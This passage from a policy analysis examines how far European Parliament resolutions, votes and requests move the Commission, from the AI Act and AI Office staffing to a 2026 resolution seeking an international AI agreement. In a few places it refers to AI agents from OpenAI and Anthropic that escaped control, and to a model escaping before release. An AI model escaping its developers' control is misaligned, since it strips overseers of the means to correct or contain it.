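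The Parliament can veto delegated acts, the technical changes the Commission may make to a law without a new vote on the whole text. In the AI Act these include changes to the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk. MEPs have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and they need a majority of all members. A veto could stop the Commission from raising the threshold far enough to exempt a company, but could not force the Commission to lower it or open an investigation. MEPs had the same kind of power over the limits for the car emissions road test in 2016, but an attempt to use it lost by six votes.

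The act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council, and to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. That is two years after the first enforcement, so MEPs have had to use questions in the meantime. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied in June that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, of whom over 40 worked in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AI Office officials had told Politico in April that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

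Staffing is one of the few areas where MEPs have real power, because they can use the EU's annual budget to pay for more posts. The office would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, but funding more posts would address McNamara's complaint more directly than another debate.

MEPs could also have tried to change the AI Act itself in spring 2026, when they were already amending it through the omnibus. However, their negotiators and the Council agreed on that bill on 7 May, the day after the committee's debate on Mythos. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Reopening the deal to add rules on testing would have endangered the 2 August deadline and the ban on nudification apps. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures in July, too late for the bill. MEPs who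 want to narrow the research exemption now need the Commission to propose another amendment.

### The October debate and the November resolution

Before MEPs voted on anything, von der Leyen moved closer to those who wanted restraint. In her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September, she called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She echoed warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's public statements seem to have influenced her at least as much as MEPs' spring debates, in which most speakers had asked for European models and better defences.

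In the plenary debate on 22 October, MEPs broadly agreed that the EU needed international rules that included the United States and China, as Soares reported. Several compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules. Axel Voss, the German conservative, wanted an inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would include mandatory testing before AI systems go on the market and a duty to report incidents. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, objected to leaving the matter to companies, saying that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay.

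Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission, preferred to build on existing forums such as the G7, the G20 and the network of national AI safety institutes. He offered more cooperation on evaluating models and verifying claims about them, but no new European law. The debate also returned to the withdrawn liability directive.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who had negotiated the omnibus, argued against more regulation. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding new rules while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. In her view, a region that wants to shape global AI rules must also lead in developing AI. The June restrictions supported part of her argument, because no European safety rule could have kept Mythos available once Washington decided to cut it off. Lagodinsky replied that escaped agents and improving hacking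 abilities were reasons to strengthen the safeguards.

The two positions conflict less than they seemed to in the debate. The strictest rules apply only to the most capable models, most of which come from American and Chinese companies, so tighter rules on testing those models would put little burden on European developers for now. That could change if companies such as Mistral catch up, as Kokalari hopes they will. Her argument is stronger against rules for the many European companies that build products on other firms' models.

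Another argument for waiting is that the Commission has barely begun to use its existing powers. Even McNamara and Benifei, who want tougher enforcement, said that the AI Act was adequate for agents. In an October interview reported by Inside IT, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing, but added that a company that considered its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The research exemption weakens the case for waiting. If the lawyers who dispute the Commission's authority are right, only a change in the law, not better enforcement, would cover a model that escapes before release.

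On 12 November MEPs adopted a resolution calling for the EU to take a leading role in an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. It passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution deals mainly with AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own institutions. MEPs asked for human oversight of AI in those institutions, new rights to protect people's likeness and a small office in the Parliament to assess the effects of AI laws. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many MEPs would support stricter duties for the makers of frontier models.

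Virkkunen was already seeking an international agreement for the Commission through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the Commission hoped that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would improve its chances, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. The Parliament's vote gives the Commission some backing in those talks but no new means of persuading Washington or Beijing. Inspectors could not check an AI agreement by counting and weighing material that is hard to make, as nuclear inspectors do, because a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. They would have to look inside companies' data centres, and few of the most important ones are in the EU. The Commission's written reply to the resolution is normally due by mid-February 2027.

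## How the cases compare, and how often the Commission does what it is asked

The table below lists 18 demands by MEPs, the oldest from 1997 and the latest for an international AI agreement. Each is dated to the day MEPs voted, debated or wrote. The Commission's "first matching act" is its first public step towards at least part of what they wanted. Where they wanted a law, the act is the proposal, not a speech promising one. The table leaves out MEPs' calls for action against OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents, because MEPs made these in scattered statements with no single date.

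| Demand | Instrument | Date | Commission's first matching act | Months between | Already planned? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take food safety away from the agriculture department | Inquiry and threat of censure | 19 Feb 1997 | Plan to reorganise, mid-Jan 1997 | −1 | Probably not | Done in 1997 |
| Better safeguards for bank data | Refusal of consent | 11 Feb 2010 | Request to open new talks, 24 Mar 2010 | 1 | Talks yes, safeguards no | New agreement, 2010 |
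| Stronger data protection | Resolution | 6 Jul 2011 | GDPR proposal, 25 Jan 2012 | 7 | Yes | Law, 2016 |
| Suspend the bank data agreement | Resolution | 23 Oct 2013 | None | – | No | Refused |
| Suspend Safe Harbour | Resolution | 12 Mar 2014 | None | – | No | Court ended it, 2015 |
| Stricter approval of cars | Resolution | 27 Oct 2015 | Proposal, 27 Jan 2016 | 3 | Yes | Law, 2018 |
| Liability law for robots | Article 225 request | 16 Feb 2017 | None | – | No | No law |
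| One commissioner for air quality and car emissions | Resolution after an inquiry | 4 Apr 2017 | None | – | No | Refused |
| Law on AI ethics | Article 225 request | 20 Oct 2020 | AI Act proposal, 21 Apr 2021 | 6 | Yes | Law, 2024 |
| Law on AI liability | Article 225 request | 20 Oct 2020 | Proposal, 28 Sep 2022 | 23 | Under review | Withdrawn, 2025 |
| Ban on facial recognition in public | Letter | 8 Mar 2021 | AI Act proposal, 21 Apr 2021 | 1 | Other bans yes, this one no | Narrow ban on live police use |
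| Security rules for connected products | Resolution | 10 Jun 2021 | Cyber Resilience Act proposal, 15 Sep 2022 | 15 | Yes | Law, 2024 |
| Duties for makers of large AI models | Amendments | 14 Jun 2023 | None | – | No | In the AI Act, 2024 |
| Law on police use of spyware | Recommendation after an inquiry | 15 Jun 2023 | None by Oct 2026 | 40 so far | No | No law |
| Compulsory checks on fundamental rights in the AI code | Letter | Late Mar 2025 | Final code, 10 Jul 2025 | 3–4 | No | Partly met |
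| Ban on nudification apps | Letter, then amendment | 15 Jan 2026 | None | – | No | Law, 2026 |
| Strategy on AI and cybersecurity | Debate | 19 May 2026 | Action plan, by mid-Jul 2026 | Under 2 | Probably | Plan published |
| International AI agreement | Resolution | 12 Nov 2026 | None yet | – | Yes | Reply due Feb 2027 |

The lags are in months, rounded to the nearest whole number. The GDPR lag, from 6 July 2011 to 25 January 2012, was six months and 19 days, or about 6.6 months, which rounds to 7. The AI liability lag, from 20 October 2020 to 28 September 2022, was 23 months and eight days, or about 23.3 months, which rounds to 23.

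Some lags depend heavily on the choice of dates. The Cyber Resilience Act's lag would shrink from 15 months to three if von der Leyen's speech of September 2021 counted as the first act. The lag for mad cow disease would change from minus one month to six if it were measured from July 1996, when MEPs set up the inquiry.

The Commission took a matching step on ten of the 18 demands, with a median lag of about three months. That is too short a time to consult the public, assess the costs and draft a major law. Its quickest proposals after a resolution or formal request were on car approval, AI and data protection, all of which it had planned before MEPs voted. It took longest over AI liability, where it had only begun a review when MEPs voted. For a new law, then, a short lag usually means that MEPs voted late in the Commission's own preparations. A quick response is better evidence of pressure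 when the step is small, such as asking the Council for permission to negotiate.

MEPs waited much longer for the laws themselves. The final law came about 31 months after their resolution for car approval, 40 months for the Cyber Resilience Act and 57 months for the GDPR. All three bills also took longer than usual to pass. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Examples of Parliament's impact* (2024) gives an average of about 22 months from the Commission's proposal to signature. These three took about 25, 28 and 51 months.

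In the other eight cases the Commission took no matching step. MEPs wrote two of the requested measures into bills themselves, a court settled one case, and one request is only weeks old. MEPs got nothing on the remaining four requests, which were for the suspension of the bank data agreement, a liability law for robots, a single commissioner for emissions, and a law on spyware.

### Ordinary resolutions

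These cases may not be typical, because people remember them for the laws that followed or the scandals that put them in the news. Three involved committees of inquiry, and the Parliament set up only seven such committees between 1993 and early 2024. Ordinary resolutions are far more common. Between 2009 and 2014, MEPs adopted 572 resolutions based on own-initiative reports and 19 formal requests for laws (Ridley, 2021, *The European Parliament as legislator*).

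The European Parliamentary Research Service lists every request that a resolution makes of the Commission, looks for an answer in the Commission's written reply, and then checks whether the Commission did what it promised. The first of these studies, *European Commission follow-up to European Parliament requests* (2017), covered 97 resolutions. According to the service's *Scrutiny Toolbox*, two later volumes cover July 2019 to May 2024 and follow the Commission's actions on ordinary resolutions until the end of July 2024.

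Diessner and Petit (2026), in *Actions speak louder than words*, used these data to follow 17 resolutions from the industry committee, which also handled the Cyber Resilience Act. The resolutions contained 432 requests. The Commission formally replied to 14 of the resolutions, each time after the three-month deadline. Those replies answered 266 requests and left 97 unanswered. The other 69 requests were in the three resolutions that received no formal reply. By the end of the period, the Commission had completed 109 new actions in response, a quarter of what MEPs had asked for.

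The table shows these figures beside two earlier counts that Ridley reports, one from the research service and the other from Andreas Maurer and Michael Wolf, political scientists at the University of Innsbruck.

| Period | Requests counted | Answered | Answered on time | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | Requests for laws, in ordinary resolutions and formal requests | – | – | One-third, fully |
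| January 2017–May 2019 | Requests for laws, in ordinary resolutions and formal requests | 66% | 11% | 56% of promised actions |
| July 2019–May 2024 | All 432 requests from the industry committee | 62% | None | 41% of promised actions, 25% of all requests |

The drop in the rate of promises kept, from 56 to 41 percent, does not show that the Commission became less reliable, because the research service's count for 2019 to 2024 includes only new actions. In 81 further cases the Commission answered that it was already working on what MEPs wanted. Counting those as promises kept raises the rate from 41 to 71 percent.

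Diessner and Petit also examined why 157 answers led to no new action. They counted 89 cases in which the Commission said it was already dealing with the matter, slightly more than the research service had found. In 35 cases the two institutions disagreed, usually about how serious the problem was or what to do about it, and sometimes about whether the Commission or the member states should act. Another 19 cases involved vague wording. In 14 of these, MEPs had asked for something so general that the Commission could cite almost anything it had done as a response, and in five the Commission had promised only to "consider" a step or had given no timetable. The last 14 cases had no obvious explanation.

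These results suggest that the famous cases make the Commission look somewhat more responsive than it is. In those cases, it matched ten of the 17 demands that are more than a few weeks old, or 59 percent. It matched 44 percent of the industry committee's demands, counting both the 109 new actions and the 81 already under way. In both groups, the Commission had already planned or started close to half of what it delivered.

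The comparison is rough. The 44 percent comes from one committee and relies on the judgement of the Parliament's own staff, who may be stricter than a neutral observer. The data also cover only resolutions that began as committee reports, so they leave out the 2021 resolution on connected products, which grew out of an oral question, and the November 2023 protest about spyware, which five political groups tabled directly.

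### Why a reply is weak evidence

The Commission has promised to reply to resolutions whether or not they change its mind, so a reply shows at most that officials read the text. The European Parliamentary Research Service classifies the replies as specific, general or mixed. A general reply can discuss a resolution's subject at length without addressing each of its requests.

The European Commission's *Follow-up, adopted on 6 March 2026, to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) responds in eight pages to a text on Europe's competitiveness by Brando Benifei, which MEPs adopted in November 2025. It mostly describes existing Commission programmes. Among many other things, MEPs had asked the Commission to strengthen the AI Office. The Commission replied that reinforcing the office and centralising oversight there would make enforcement more consistent. It had already proposed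 that centralisation in the AI omnibus six days before MEPs voted. In a count of replies, this request would be recorded as answered, but it could be mistaken for one the Commission granted.

The lack of a reply is also weak evidence that the Commission did nothing. A commissioner may already have answered in a debate, or the Commission may act later without mentioning the Parliament. The research service misses these cases because it tracks only actions that the Commission announces in its written replies. Diessner and Petit therefore could not observe whether the Commission acted on any of the 166 requests it left unanswered.

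### Formal requests for a law

Formal requests under Article 225 do not clearly succeed more often than requests for laws in ordinary resolutions, although the treaty obliges the Commission to give reasons if it refuses a formal request. Ridley reports that Maurer and Wolf's earlier study found no clear evidence that the Commission gave formal requests more weight. The 18 demands fit that finding. The Commission proposed laws after two of the three formal requests and after three ordinary resolutions, on data protection, cars and connected products. It had already planned four of those five laws.

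Maurer and Wolf (2020) examined the Parliament's practice since 1993 in a study for its constitutional affairs committee. They concluded that own-initiative reports are a "widely underestimated" way of shaping the EU's agenda, because MEPs can use them to informally align the Commission with their priorities. But an amendment by MEPs, listed on Parltrack, cites the same study for the finding that only a third of the Parliament's initiatives, formal or informal, had succeeded, and that most formal requests since 2011 had received no positive reply.

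The two readings are compatible. A success rate of one in three is respectable for non-binding texts but poor for a parliament that wants to propose laws. The rate doesn't show how much influence MEPs had, because the Commission may have planned to take many of these actions anyway.

The Commission views its recent record more favourably. In its March 2026 reply, it said it had kept von der Leyen's 2019 promise by answering Article 225 requests with legislative proposals. It did make proposals in response to both AI requests of 2020, although one came 11 months late. But it later withdrew one of the two proposals, so MEPs who count laws rather than proposals can describe the same record very differently.

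MEPs also asked for a law to protect the freedom of scientific research. In February 2024 the Commission wrote that it intended to follow up the request, and that October it began a study. More than a year after that letter, it had still not proposed a law and was describing the study as a basis for "possible future legislative action" (European Commission, 2025).

Ridley argues that MEPs would do better if they always attached a draft law, as they did in 2020 but not in 2017. Both 2020 requests led to proposals and the 2017 request did not, which supports the argument. However, von der Leyen made her promise between those years, and the Commission was already planning rules for AI by 2020, so the drafts may have made little difference. Maurer and Wolf went further and proposed that a request should automatically become a draft law if the Commission failed to act on it, which would require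 changing the treaties.

### Whether resolutions set the agenda

Another way to measure influence is to look for the Parliament's ideas in later laws rather than in the Commission's replies. In *European Parliament Resolutions* (2019), Amie Kreppel and Michael Webb of the University of Florida examined whether MEPs set the agenda or are "whistling into the wind". They collected the own-initiative resolutions of 2000 to 2015 and used software to search for later EU laws with similar wording.

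The software compared the words in each resolution with those in each law, giving rarer words more weight. In its simplest form, the measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together, so two texts that contain 100 different words between them and share 35 score 0.35. Kreppel and Webb examined the 3,000 closest pairs, which scored between about 0.31 and 0.43. They also checked that each resolution came before the idea appeared in the Commission's annual work programme, to avoid crediting MEPs with ideas the Commission had already announced. Most of the resolutions that made it into law took two years or more to do so, which is consistent with the 31 to 57 months for car approval, connected products and data protection.

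This method covers far more resolutions than any set of case studies, and it does not rely on what either institution claims. But it probably overstates MEPs' influence. Two texts on the same subject share many words, whoever had the idea first. The work programme also appears only once a year, and the Commission's preparations start earlier. The Cyber Resilience Act would count as an example of MEPs' influence, because they voted in June 2021 and the Commission published its 2022 programme that October, but the Commission had begun its study in August 2020.

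Kreppel and Webb also compared resolutions with final laws, not with the Commission's proposals, so their results don't separate what the Commission proposed in response to Parliament from what Parliament added by amendment. For example, the GDPR contains the definition of profiling that MEPs requested in 2011, but only because MEPs added it themselves after the Commission left it out.

Kreppel and Webb acknowledge in a later conference paper, *The Agenda Setting Influence of European Parliament Own Initiative Resolutions*, that the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws hides who influenced its proposals. The Commission's published plans are not a reliable guide either, since only around 40 percent of the laws the EU adopts reflect the priorities in the Commission president's annual speech and the work programme, according to Ridley. A law that appears in neither may have come from governments,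 a court ruling or a routine update.

The Parliament also claims credit too readily. Its research service names the AI Act as a stand-out example of MEPs setting the agenda between 2019 and 2024. MEPs changed the act a great deal, but the Commission had outlined it in a white paper eight months before MEPs requested the legislation.

### Four explanations

The 11 demands for something the Commission had not already planned or begun reviewing are the best test of why MEPs sometimes succeed.

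#### A binding vote

MEPs got most of what they wanted on four of the 11 demands: food safety in 1997, bank data in 2010, duties for makers of large AI models, and the ban on nudification apps. In 1997 they threatened a vote that the Commission or the Council could not ignore, and in the other three cases they used one. They made five other demands in resolutions or an Article 225 request, and the Commission met none of them. The last two demands, made in letters on facial recognition and the Code of Practice, brought partial changes.

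A non-binding text can also work if a binding vote will follow. Bardou and Delreux, in *How the European Parliament Chooses Its Battles*, argue that resolutions on international agreements give MEPs the most influence early in the negotiations. The bank data agreement fits this pattern, since MEPs set out their conditions before the 2010 talks but called for its suspension three years after consenting to it.

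The Code of Practice fits this explanation worst. MEPs had no vote on it but still got part of what they asked for. If the change was instead due to the civil society groups that made the same complaint, it is no easier to explain, because they had no vote either.

#### A bill already open

When a bill is already open, MEPs don't have to wait for a proposal, which is the slowest step. The ban on nudification apps became law about six months after the letter of January 2026, while the Commission took 23 months just to propose a law on AI liability. MEPs also used open bills to get higher fines in the GDPR and longer support periods in the Cyber Resilience Act. But the Commission decides when to open a bill and on what subject, so MEPs cannot count on having a suitable one when they need it.

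Live facial recognition fits this pattern worst. The AI Act was open for more than two years, and MEPs still gave up their demand for a complete ban in the final talks. An open bill gives MEPs a place in the negotiations, but they still have to choose which demands to trade away. MEPs also succeeded in 1997 and 2010 without an open bill.

#### Opposition from governments

Resistance from governments explains several failures. It made a spyware law look hopeless and contributed to the withdrawal of the AI liability directive. The Commission also could not have suspended the bank data agreement without the Council. It has little reason to spend two years preparing a bill that the Council will ignore.

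Safe Harbour contradicts this explanation most clearly, because the Commission could have suspended it without a formal vote in the Council and still chose to negotiate. The request for a single commissioner for emissions did not depend on governments either. Governments also don't always get their way. MEPs overcame much of their opposition to the duties for makers of large AI models and to the ban on spying on journalists.

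The Council sometimes asks for the same thing as the Parliament. In March 2021, for example, it called for rules on connected products before MEPs did. Governments' support may therefore explain some of the Parliament's successes, just as their opposition explains failures, but support is harder to see in the record because nobody has to overcome it.

#### Public scandal

A scandal can make the Commission act quickly. It announced stricter car approval within a week of the Volkswagen revelations, and MEPs probably would not have banned nudification apps in 2026 without the Grok scandal. But scandals also preceded some of the Parliament's clearest failures. Spyware is the strongest counterexample, because even attacks on the Commission's own staff did not lead it to propose the law that MEPs wanted.

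Whether the Commission acts may depend on whom the scandal embarrasses. Volkswagen and xAI were companies that few politicians wanted to defend. The Snowden disclosures and Pegasus embarrassed intelligence services and the governments that controlled them, including some with votes in the Council. Mad cow disease is a partial exception, because MEPs put most of the blame on the British government. But the reform they won changed the Commission's own departments and did not depend on the British government.

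#### Telling them apart

Whether MEPs had a binding vote is the explanation that best fits the Commission's responses to the 11 demands, but 11 are too few to prove much, and four of them concern the AI Act or its code. The explanations also overlap. MEPs can vote on a law only once the Commission has proposed it, and the Commission is slow to propose laws that governments will block. On spyware, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of MEPs having no vote from the effect of governments' opposition.

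The two requests to reorganise the Commission offer the best evidence for telling the four explanations apart. Both followed a public health scandal and an inquiry, and neither needed the Council's agreement or an amendment to a bill. The Commission agreed in 1997, when MEPs were discussing whether to dismiss it, and refused in 2017, when they were not. The cases differed in other ways too, but the other three explanations account for less of the contrast.
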